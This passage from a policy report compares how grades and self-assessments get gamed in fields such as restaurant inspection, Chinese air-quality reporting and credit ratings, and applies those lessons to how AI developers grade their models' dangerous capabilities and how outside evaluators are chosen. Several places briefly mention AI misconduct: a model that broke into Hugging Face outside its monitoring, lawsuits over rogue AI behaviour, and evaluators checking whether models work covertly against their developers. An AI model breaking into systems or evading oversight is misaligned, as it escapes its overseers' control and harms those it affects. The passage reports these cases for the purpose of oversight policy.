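All four mistakes are easy to make. The manufacturer twice counted a document as a practice, once counted a plan as finished work, and once misunderstood a technical rule. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) ‐ Assessments* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) lists all four requirements among the ten that government assessors most often found unmet. Several others on the list are tasks that staff must repeat, such as reviewing security logs and assessing risks. A company can write a procedure for these tasks and then stop following it.

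Leaving systems out of the rating causes larger errors. A company might score its main office network but forget a factory machine, a research laboratory or an outside supplier that stores its files. MORSECORP, for example, used another company to host its email without making sure that the host met the government's security standards. A careful score of MORSECORP's own servers would have missed this problem.

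A single wrong assumption can affect every requirement, so a huge gap between two scores does not prove a deliberate lie. Aero Turbine, another contractor that settled with the government, had assumed that the controls it used to comply with export law also met its cybersecurity obligations. Radical Compliance's *False Claims Act and Cybersecurity, Part II* (2025) explains that neither the company nor Gallant, the other party to the settlement, had checked.

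The False Claims Act, which the government used in these cases, doesn't require such proof. A company can be liable if it deliberately avoided learning the truth or recklessly disregarded it. This makes sense for protecting public money, but it means even a successful case may not reveal whether a company manipulated its score or never checked it.

AI developers could make similar mistakes. A company might give itself full marks for monitoring its models because it has a monitoring system, even if the system doesn't cover every model in use. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, didn't cover the model that broke into Hugging Face. The defence cases show that an organisation's rating of itself can be badly wrong even when the questions are specific and a false answer can lead to a lawsuit. They don't show how often AI companies overrate themselves, because most of the contractors are in different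 kinds of business from AI companies and have different incentives.

### When outsiders grade AI developers

Several outside organisations grade AI developers' risk management. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. The institute collects evidence from public sources and a company questionnaire, and a panel of experts then assigns letter grades. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and used 35 indicators in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and information sharing.

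SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the maturity of companies' risk management as a percentage. In July 2025, the magazine TIME reported that no company had scored better than "weak". The two organisations largely agreed on which were the better of the five companies they had both graded.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
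| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

The letter grades put eight pairs of these companies in a clear order, and SaferAI's percentages put all but one of those pairs, Google DeepMind and Meta, in the same order. This agreement is encouraging, but both raters relied heavily on the same public documents, so they could share the same mistakes. All these grades predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

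*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or a capability threshold at which it would pause development. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, co-authored the paper, so its results don't independently confirm SaferAI's low ratings.

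Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could score 52% by adopting the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks for each criterion. Because they scored documents, a company could get most of that improvement by copying other companies' commitments into its own framework. For example, a promise to keep the yearly risk of a catastrophe below 0.1% might earn points for setting a numerical limit, even if the company had no reliable way to measure the risk.

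A company can also score poorly despite doing some good safety research. Campos told TIME that this happened to Google because it made few firm commitments in its policies. Anthropic's rating fell partly because it had weakened its promise to protect its models against insiders shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. SaferAI had also made its method more detailed since the previous ratings in October 2024, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret.

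Better documents still have some value, because a specific commitment gives employees and critics something to hold a company to, as the Midas Project tried to do with GPT-5.3-Codex. A company's grade on the Future of Life Institute's index is harder to raise through writing alone, because the index includes tests of how models behave. However, a company may still be able to raise its grade by answering the questionnaire more fully, without changing what it does.

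These outside ratings would deserve at most "Medium" confidence by the Defense Department's standards, because the graders rely mostly on what companies choose to publish or tell them. They can check whether a developer has promised to rehearse its incident plan every year, but they usually can't see the results of the last rehearsal.

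## What happened when other fields used grades?

Grades and targets in other fields have led to manipulated figures, overly generous ratings and, in some cases, real improvements. These effects are often easier to see than in AI because researchers can study thousands of scores near a cutoff or compare the official record with an outside one.

### Scores that gather at a line

In July 2010, New York City began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene. Inspectors add points for each violation. A restaurant with fewer than 14 points gets an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) analysed 126,938 inspections of 23,153 restaurants from before and after the change.

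Before grading, inspectors gave 1,424 scores of 13 and 1,784 scores of 14. Afterwards they gave 3,923 scores of 13 and 1,416 of 14. The share of these borderline scores that were 13, and so would earn an A, rose from 44% to 73%, far more than chance could explain.

City inspectors set the scores, so the cluster isn't evidence that restaurants falsified anything. Inspectors may have been reluctant to deny a restaurant an A over a single point, and the rules often gave them discretion. Some minor violations could carry from 2 to 28 points, depending on how serious the inspector thought they were. A small difference in a count could also change the score, since 30 fresh mouse droppings in one area carried 6 points and 31 carried 7.

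Lenient inspectors are probably a better explanation for the 13s than restaurants cleaning up just enough to get an A, though Ho couldn't rule this out. Average scores got worse over time, which doesn't suggest that restaurants were generally getting cleaner. A restaurant's score at one routine inspection also explained less than 2% of the variation at the next, compared with about 25% in San Diego, so a restaurant would struggle to aim for exactly 13. Some of the 13s may also come from appeals, because a hearing could lower a score and the city seems to have replaced the original score in its records.

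The cluster was sharpest at second inspections. A restaurant that missed an A the first time was inspected again about a month later, and the second score decided its grade. The city cited these inspections as evidence of progress, because 38% of restaurants that had first scored 14 to 27 then got an A. But Ho pointed out that the process could be random, since about the same share of all restaurants, 39%, got an A at their first inspection. If every inspection gave a restaurant a 39% chance of an A, two inspections would give it a 63% chance of at least one. An AI developer that repeats a test and reports only the lowest score benefits from chance in the same way.

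Some restaurants avoided showing a poor grade. Owners who appealed could display a "grade pending" card until their hearing, and virtually none of the restaurants inspected in December 2011 displayed a B or C. Ho also cites a newspaper report that several pizzerias and a bagel shop had registered as supermarkets or wholesalers, which the city didn't grade. xAI's argument that its limit on lying didn't apply to a coding model had a similar effect.

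The evidence that grading made food safer is mixed. Ho found no discernible fall in food poisoning in New York. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?*, an evaluation of a restaurant grading policy, concludes that restaurants complied better with food safety rules. But it measured compliance by inspection scores, which can also improve when inspectors become more lenient. An influential study attributed a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning to grading in Los Angeles, but a 2019 working paper listed on RegLab's *Information Disclosure* page disputes that finding.

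In China, city governments reported their own pollution figures, which the central government used to evaluate local officials. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the city's air pollution index was 100 or lower. From 2003, a city needed 80% blue-sky days to qualify for a national environmental award, and from 2007 it needed 85%. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, a study of 37 large cities, found a significant break in the reported index values at 100.

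*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) found the same kind of break in about half of the cities it examined. An earlier version (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) sets out the method. Ghanem and Zhang used confidential daily readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010 to test whether days just below the limit were much more common than days just above it. For PM10, the small airborne particles responsible for most of the bad days, 61 cities had a significant break, compared with the five or so that chance alone would have produced. When they repeated the test at arbitrary levels, where cities had nothing to gain, they found almost no breaks.

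Cities could also get more blue-sky days by actually reducing pollution, for example by temporarily closing factories. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this would produce a cluster of days below the limit but not a sudden break, because officials can't control the weather well enough to keep getting readings just under it. Changing the recorded figure is much more precise. Officials could have done this by discarding the worst hours and blaming faulty equipment, since a daily PM10 average needed only 12 hours of valid data.

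The study's main weakness is that it had no independent pollution readings to compare with the official ones, so Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive. As a second check, they compared 13 pairs of neighbouring cities on days with similar weather. In nine pairs, the readings differed in ways the weather didn't explain, mostly on clear days with little wind. That fits manipulation, because residents are less likely to question a good reading when the air looks clear. But the cities may also have had different amounts of pollution.

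*A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that Beijing manipulated a minority of its reported blue-sky days, between 4% and 16.8% each year. If it reported 300 such days, between 12 and 50 would be suspect.

A test for breaks also misses some manipulation. If a city subtracted ten points from every reading, a day at 105 would become 95 and a day at 115 would become 105. The city would gain blue-sky days without leaving a gap above the line, because days with higher readings would shift down to fill it.

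### When a target changes conduct as well as figures

English ambulance services had to reach 75% of category A calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. From 2002 to 2005, the government included this target in published ratings of zero to three stars. A service with no stars was publicly named as failing, and its chief executive could lose their job.

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares England with Wales and Scotland, which adopted the same target but did not publish rankings. In England, the number of services that met the target rose from 3 of 32 in 2000–2001 to 26 of 31 in 2004–2005. From 2004, the Welsh and Scottish services reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time. Wales lowered its target to 65% and then to 60%, but its service still missed both.

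The comparison isn't perfect, because Wales also had old ambulances, inflexible shifts and weak management. But Wales spent more per person than rural services in England, so lower spending doesn't explain its results. Neither do differences in classification, since auditors found that using England's categories would have changed the number of category A calls in Wales by only 0.6%.

Some of England's improvement was real. London's ambulance service raised the share of category A calls it reached in time from 40% to 75.1% after a programme of better planning and management. In Essex, new managers bought vehicles and equipment, improved staffing and expanded care outside normal hours. In the *BMJ* debate article *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) argued that targets had led to real improvements in care.

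Some of the figures were false, however. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes an official review that found evidence of "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance services. The number of calls should normally fall gradually as response times get longer, but some services' records had a spike at eight minutes followed by a sudden drop. This strongly suggests that staff had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to eight minutes or less.

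Services also had some freedom to decide which calls belonged in category A. The share of emergency calls they put there ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%, a difference too large for local health needs to explain. A service that reaches 700 of its 1,000 category A calls in time has a success rate of 70%. If it moves 70 of the late calls to a less urgent category, the rate rises to just over 75%, although no ambulance arrives sooner.

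Nobody did a systematic audit, so Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the reported improvement was genuine. The national comparison is good evidence that publishing rankings changed something, but the change could have been faster ambulances, altered records or both.

The target also directed effort towards what the star ratings measured. The ratings included no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and in each of the five years only one English service reached 75% of those calls within eight minutes. Neglecting unmeasured work had worse consequences in hospitals. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

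A survey of patients suggests that waiting times in hospital emergency departments improved, although official figures probably made the service look better than it was. According to the official figures, the departments dealt with 96% of patients within four hours in 2004–2005. Only 77% of patients in the survey reported this, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but that wouldn't explain the rise unless their memories had changed.

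### Ratings checked against outside records

The US government gives nursing homes one to five stars, using state inspections and data on staffing and residents' health. The homes supply the health data, and they also reported their own staffing until the government switched to payroll records in 2018. *Medicare Star Ratings Allow Nursing Homes to Game the System*, published by The New York Times in 2014, looked at more than 50 homes on a federal watch list for poor quality. Nearly two-thirds of them had four or five stars for staffing and quality measures, at a time when homes reported the data for both.

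Such a gap is suspicious, but homes are put on the watch list for poor inspections, so their other ratings will tend to look better by comparison. Checking what homes reported about particular events is more revealing. In *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls* (2020), Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry used hospital bills from 2011 to 2015 to identify 150,828 falls that seriously injured residents. The homes had reported only 57.5% of them in the data used for the ratings.

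A home that reported at this rate would appear to have had six serious falls for every ten that occurred. Reporting also varied so much between homes that their official fall rates had a correlation of only 0.22 with the rates calculated from hospital bills, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the official figures were a poor guide to which homes were safer. Homes may not have hidden falls deliberately, since busy staff may fill in forms badly. But mistakes that leave out injuries improve a home's rating, so managers have little reason to look for them.

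Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are a different case because outside agencies issued them. Banks bundled mortgages into securities, then often combined slices of those securities into collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. Investors in the top slice of a CDO were repaid first, so it could earn an AAA rating even if the underlying debts were risky. A larger AAA slice made a deal more profitable for the bank that created it.

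*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the AAA-rated share of 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) with the share supported by a leading rating agency's own model. The agency frequently approved a larger share than its model supported. For example, if the model supported AAA for 60% of a billion-dollar deal and the agency approved 70%, investors would be buying $100 million of AAA-rated debt that didn't qualify for AAA under the model.

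The agency made the largest adjustments to the deals with the least favourable model results. Analysts can have good reasons to overrule a model, but Griffin and Tang could not explain this pattern by the features that should have mattered. The deals with the largest adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next rating down.

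Griffin and Tang's evidence concerns CDOs and does not show that all top-rated mortgage debt was equally bad. Ospina and Uhlig's *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018) found that the AAA-rated mortgage securities themselves had lost an average of only 2.3% by the end of 2013, and it describes the errors in those ratings as modest. Downgrades can exaggerate how inflated the original ratings were, because an agency may cut a rating during a panic even if investors eventually get most of their money back.

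The banks that created the deals usually paid for the ratings, which gave the agency a motive to please them, but the adjustments don't prove that it intended to. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effects of a similar conflict of interest.

### When the top grade fills up

The European Union redefined its energy grades for household appliances because so many appliances had earned the top grade. The labels, introduced in the 1990s, ran from A, the most efficient, to G. By 2006, about two-thirds of the fridges and washing machines sold had an A, according to European Commission figures. The EU added A+, A++ and eventually A+++. By 2017, more than 90% of the fridges and washing machines sold were A+ or better.

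Most of this crowding came from appliances becoming more efficient, not from rating inflation. But buyers learned less from the labels than before. The EU had also banned the least efficient appliances, and A+ became the lowest class it allowed for most new fridges. A buyer might reasonably have thought an A+ fridge was among the best on sale, when it was among the worst.

The extra grades may also have weakened the incentive to buy efficient appliances. In *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco-Labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice* (2012), Heinzle and Wüstenhagen asked German consumers to choose between televisions with different features and labels. People gave energy efficiency less weight when the scale extended beyond A than when it ran from A to G. They apparently saw less difference between A+++ and A+ than between A and C. The choices were hypothetical, so the effect in shops may have been different.

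In March 2021, the EU returned to a scale from A to G for fridges, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions. It set the new standards high enough to leave the A class almost empty, so that manufacturers had room to improve. An appliance that had been A+++ could become a B without using more electricity. For some products the EU also changed the tests, so buyers couldn't convert every old grade into a new one. But for several months before the switch, manufacturers had to supply both labels with many appliances, which made it clear that the product hadn't changed when its grade did.

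England also changed its ambulance targets in ways that made them harder to meet. From April 2008, the clock started when the call came in, instead of when staff had established where the caller was and what was wrong. NHS England replaced the targets altogether in 2017, and its *Ambulance Response* (2018) presents the new ones as a way to remove "hidden" and long waits, including those of frail and elderly patients. Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times*, updated in June 2025, reports that services had consistently missed the new targets since early 2021. The new targets did not hide these failures, though pressure on the health service may have contributed more to them than the definitions did.

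### Which findings carry over to AI?

The table compares these cases with AI developers' capability grades on five conditions that affect how easily a rating can mislead and how easily researchers can detect when it does.

| Case | Continuous score beneath the grade | High stakes at the line | Measurement by the rated party | Many observations | Later checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York restaurants | Yes | Yes | No, city inspectors | Yes | Partly, through new inspections |
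| Chinese cities | Yes | Yes, for officials | Yes | Yes | Little during the period studied |
| English ambulances | Yes | Yes, for managers | Yes | Yes | Occasional reviews |
| US nursing homes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, through inspections and hospital bills |
| CDOs | Yes | Yes | No, but the bank usually paid the agency | Yes | Yes, through defaults and downgrades |
| EU energy labels | Yes | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Yes, through spot checks |
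| AI capability grades | Partly, because judgement combines several scores | Yes for Critical, less for High | Mostly | No | Some outside tests, but not routine |

The conditions that make manipulation possible in other fields also exist in AI grading, but developers have published too few results near a grade threshold to apply the test used on Chinese cities. Ho had more than 5,000 scores at 13 and 14 after grading began. Even with more data, the test would not detect a developer that used weak elicitation for every model, just as it would not detect a city that subtracted ten points from every reading. Researchers would also have to check for manipulation in both directions, because a developer that wants publicity may prefer the higher grade.

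The gap between self-reported and outside figures in nursing homes and emergency departments is a reason for caution about AI developers' grades. Developers run most of their own tests and choose which results to publish, and there is no equivalent of a hospital bill to reveal a missing result. But the size of those gaps, such as the roughly 42% of serious falls that nursing homes failed to report, can't be used to estimate how often a developer leaves out a worrying test. A developer also makes far fewer decisions about grades than a nursing home makes about forms, so a few careful people could check every grading decision.

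New York's inspectors were paid no more for giving an A, but their scores still clustered on the A side of the cutoff. The same probably applies to outside graders of AI, who may also hesitate to impose heavy restrictions over a single point. Moving the decision outside the company would remove the company's commercial motive, but not this reluctance.

The rating of CDOs is the closest parallel to how OpenAI grades its models, because in both cases people can overrule a numerical result. Griffin and Tang found that the adjustments to CDO ratings had mostly favoured the banks. OpenAI's published grades show no such pattern, and Astra's grades for biology and cybersecurity were cautious. However, Griffin and Tang could calculate what the rating model alone would have allowed in hundreds of deals. Nobody can do the same for OpenAI's grades, because OpenAI has no formula for combining its tests.

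The improvement in England's ambulance services is harder to apply to capability grades. An ambulance service can meet its target honestly by getting faster, and a manufacturer can earn a better energy label by making a more efficient fridge. A developer can honestly lower a capability grade only by making its model less capable or removing a dangerous ability during training. Developers usually want more capable models, so honest effort tends to raise the grade. The benefits of grading should instead appear in the safeguards that a High grade triggers, such as the monitoring and access limits that OpenAI introduced for Astra. Ratings of risk management are closer to the ambulance case, because a company can earn a better rating by rehearsing its incident plan or fixing its security.

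Both kinds of rating probably also lead people to neglect unmeasured work. A company that must test for biological, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks before every release has less time for other dangers. Persuasion may be an example, but nobody has measured whether OpenAI moved staff or money away from it when it stopped grading it, so the parallel with the cancelled eye appointments is plausible but unconfirmed.

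## Which rules would make a grade harder to game?

A few rules about timing and disclosure would be fairly easy to adopt and would make boundary gaming and redefinition much easier to spot. Rating inflation is harder to prevent because someone other than the developer has to check the grade, and developers currently choose who checks.

### Rules for results near a line

If a developer publishes its indicative thresholds before it tests a model, it can't change them after seeing the score. Hong and colleagues similarly registered the main outcome of their laboratory trial in advance. OpenAI published Astra's biology scores together with the new thresholds for Critical, so readers can't tell whether it set the thresholds before it saw the scores.

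The drawback is that testing may show that the threshold was badly chosen. A developer could still correct it, as long as the developer published the old and new figures and explained the change. A dishonest developer could get round the rule by testing the model informally and then announcing a threshold just above the result. To prevent that, developers would have to register the threshold with an outsider before they finished training the model.

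A safety margin allows for scores that understate a model's ability. In the earlier example, the line was at 60 and better elicitation could add up to 8 points, so a developer that uses a margin of 8 grades a model High if it scores 52 or more. But this gives the developer a reason to lower scores just above 52. If it can lower a score by 3 points without being caught, it will report 51 for a model whose honest score is 54 and whose full ability may be 62. A margin of 11 covers both problems. The developer must then grade a model High if its reported score is 49 or more, so any model reported below 49 has an honest score below 52 and a full ability below 60.

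A margin therefore limits the harm from gaming but does not remove the incentive. It will also restrict some models that are well short of the real threshold.

Publishing the scores beneath a grade helps readers see how close a model came to a threshold. Without a number, they can miss a lot, as a 2026 dispute about Anthropic shows. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

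"About 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2", though Anthropic had some reason for its wording, since it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The difference also mattered for Anthropic's early warning threshold, which METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the line for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

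Developers object that disclosure can help rivals and criminals. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that explaining what drove the speed-up would give others a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a good argument for withholding methods, test questions and dangerous answers, but a much weaker one for withholding a score and its threshold, because knowing that Astra scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60 on a test of virus shells doesn't help anyone build a virus.

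A developer can also disclose selectively, for instance by repeating a test and publishing the lowest score. If the highest score counted instead, repeating a test could never lower the grade, but some models would be graded too high, because a model just below a threshold will probably score above it at least once in ten tests. Averaging a fixed number of runs is fairer, provided that the developer logs every run and an outsider can inspect the log.

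None of these rules helps if the testers never get the model to show what it can do. OpenAI has written that a model's performance depends partly on the "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. A minimum standard for eliciting capabilities could specify the harness, the number of attempts, the hours allowed and the use of a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI already tests capabilities at the model's highest reasoning effort setting, which it describes as a way to find an upper bound, but a better harness could still raise the score.

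Thorough elicitation takes time and expertise. Astra's attack on a browser took 41 hours and expert supervision. A fixed standard for elicitation will also go out of date, and a developer could technically meet it with badly written prompts. A more robust rule would let outside testers try to beat the developer's score on the same model. If they beat it by more than the safety margin, the developer would have to grade the model again. The testers would need a version that doesn't refuse requests, so the developer would have to trust them with a dangerous model.

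### Rules for changing a definition

A notice period would stop a developer from loosening a threshold just before it releases a model. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework the day before it released o3, and Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. With a 90-day notice period, the old rules would have applied to both models.

The 90-day waiting period should apply only to changes that make a threshold harder to reach or reduce what it requires. Developers can fairly object that thresholds must change as they learn more. If testers discover that a model graded below High is already dangerous, the developer should be able to correct the definition immediately. Five of the 17 changes in OpenAI's rewrite were hard to classify, and the safest approach is to make such changes wait too.

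A strict rule might also discourage caution. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. If it had been unable to narrow the standard in time, it might have released the model without claiming ASL-3.

A developer can also change what a grade requires by reinterpreting the text without editing it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied on a reading of its own rule that critics rejected. A rule requiring notice of changes would not cover this unless developers also had to publish important interpretations and treat them as changes.

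A literal ban on changing definitions while any model is under assessment could freeze a large developer's framework for years, because large developers are nearly always assessing something. Grading each model under the rules in force when its assessment began would be more practical, but a developer could then delay the official start until a new definition was ready. The start of the main training run would be a better cut-off, because it leaves records that are hard to backdate.

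The most informative rule would make a developer grade the same models under both the old and new definitions. In the earlier example, a company used to grade a model High if it could find unknown flaws in well-protected software, and now does so only if the model can also exploit them without help. The models in the table are invented.

| Model | What it can do | Old definition | New definition |
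|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2024 | Finds no unknown flaws | Medium | Medium |
| B, 2025 | Finds a few, but needs help to exploit them | High | Medium |
| C, early 2026 | Finds many, but needs help to exploit them | High | Medium |
| D, late 2026 | Finds many and exploits them without help | High | High |

Suppose the company changed its definition after it released B. If it published only High for B and Medium for C, readers would think the newer model was less dangerous. The comparison lets them see that C is more capable than B and that the new wording lowered both models' grades.

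The comparison makes a bad change visible but doesn't prevent it. It takes little work if the company has kept its old test results, but more if the new definition needs new tests, which then have to be run on old models. A company could leave out the models whose grades would fall, so the rule should cover every model released in, say, the previous two years.

### What happened when pollution auditors stopped depending on polluters

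All these rules depend on the underlying results being honest. The best evidence on how to make them honest comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator to change how auditors inspected factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Under the usual system, each factory with high pollution potential hired and paid a private firm to measure its emissions. As safeguards, an auditor couldn't inspect the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

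The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half stayed in the usual system, and the others had four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

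In the usual system, the repeat readings showed that 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they attract less attention than very low ones. The changes cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. This left false reports in roughly 6% of audits, so at most that share could still have had false readings just below the limit.

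Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came mainly from the new arrangements, not from more honest auditors. Factories in the new system, especially the dirtiest, also reduced their pollution.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depended on each other, because repeat readings do little good if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to get hired, and assigning auditors at random does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. They also have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, though it doesn't come from the experiment's randomization.

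### Who chooses the assessors of AI models?

When an AI developer selects and pays its assessor, the assessor's next contract depends on the company it is judging. Gujarat's new system removed that dependence and added a second team that could expose a false report. Safeguards against conflicts of interest are useful, but Gujarat already had several when 29% of its audits were false.

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to give outside assessors more access. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic had announced an arrangement with METR a month earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

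The terms of access differ a good deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access will not be comparable to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes six METR staff with company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors.

| Feature | Gujarat's new system | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
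|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Researchers, at random | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Anthropic |
| Who pays | A central pool | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs | METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but companies supply access and computing credits |
| Limits on access | Auditors measured pollution at the factory | OpenAI decides on each request for more access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
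| Limits on reporting | Reports went to the factory and the regulator | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models | Narrow redactions, but no veto over findings |
| Second team to check the work | Yes, for 20% of readings | None announced | None announced |

Neither assessor in the table takes a fee, which removes one of the problems that Gujarat had. METR's *Featured Research* confirms that METR takes no fee for any of its risk assessments. But an assessor that depends on a company for access may still worry about losing that access after a harsh report.

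There is some evidence against this worry, because Anthropic didn't punish one evaluator that criticized it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. One case can't show that every critic will be invited back.

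The bigger limitation of OpenAI's programme is that none of the announced assessments is meant to check whether a model is High or Critical. Apollo will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour, and Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of alignment. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks like contract work, though he considers all four organisations good choices.

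The restrictions also affect the evidence that could expose gaming, such as earlier drafts and testimony from staff. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show whether testers stopped early because a score was near a threshold.

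Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of what assessors examine. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. The agreements also contain some real protections, since Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings unredacted.

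Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the Gujarat model on publication, since METR can challenge redactions in public, but only some of Anthropic's assessors can do this. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish, even though these weapons are among the most serious risks. Anthropic said it would consider expanding these publication rights.

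To copy Gujarat more closely, developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign a qualified assessor to each model. A second assessor would repeat a sample of the tests, and accurate assessors would get more work. Large developers release few enough models that the second assessor might be able to check every grade.

The comparison with factories is limited because nobody can directly measure whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. Engineers can measure the same chimney twice, and anyone can rerun an automated test if the developer keeps the model, but two honest assessors could reach different conclusions about weapons risk. Paying assessors for agreeing with each other might then reward caution about unusual findings instead of accuracy. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so even random selection would leave assessors who know the companies well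 and may want to work for them. Each additional team with access also makes it harder to keep a dangerous model secure.

### What the laws control

A law can regulate how a developer defines its grades or require its published statements to be true. Existing laws that mention risk frameworks mostly let developers define the grades themselves.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, has the most extensive rules for defining grades. Signatories must set measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The unreached tier should prevent the problem that made the EU's old energy labels uninformative, where products crowded into the top grades. The Code also calls for safety margins and for testers to elicit as much capability from a model as realistic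 attackers could.

But each developer writes its own tiers, so the Code controls the form of a tier's definition but not its threshold. For instance, OpenAI based the document that explains how its practices fit the Code on parts of its own Preparedness Framework. A developer could set the next tier so high that none of its models would reach it for years. The AI Act does provide some check on whether developers are truthful, because the European Commission can fine a developer that gives it misleading information in response to a formal request.

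California's SB 53 mainly regulates whether published statements are true. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds, and must follow it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that knowingly published too low a grade could break this rule. An honest mistake would probably be excused, but a company that had never run the relevant test would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable.

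The law doesn't stop a developer from redefining High. After a material change to its framework, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so readers may learn about a looser threshold only after it has taken effect.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, so it also does more to keep developers' statements truthful than to control how they define a grade.

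General consumer protection law can cover false claims about safety too. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state sued the company in November 2026, accusing it of misleading consumers about its efforts to test models safely. The case could show how courts treat such claims, but it isn't about whether a particular grade was right. Reuters also mentions a proposed federal bill that would require independent security audits. These audits would make grades more reliable only if the auditors checked the grades as well as the security of the company's computers.

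### Penalties that encourage gaming

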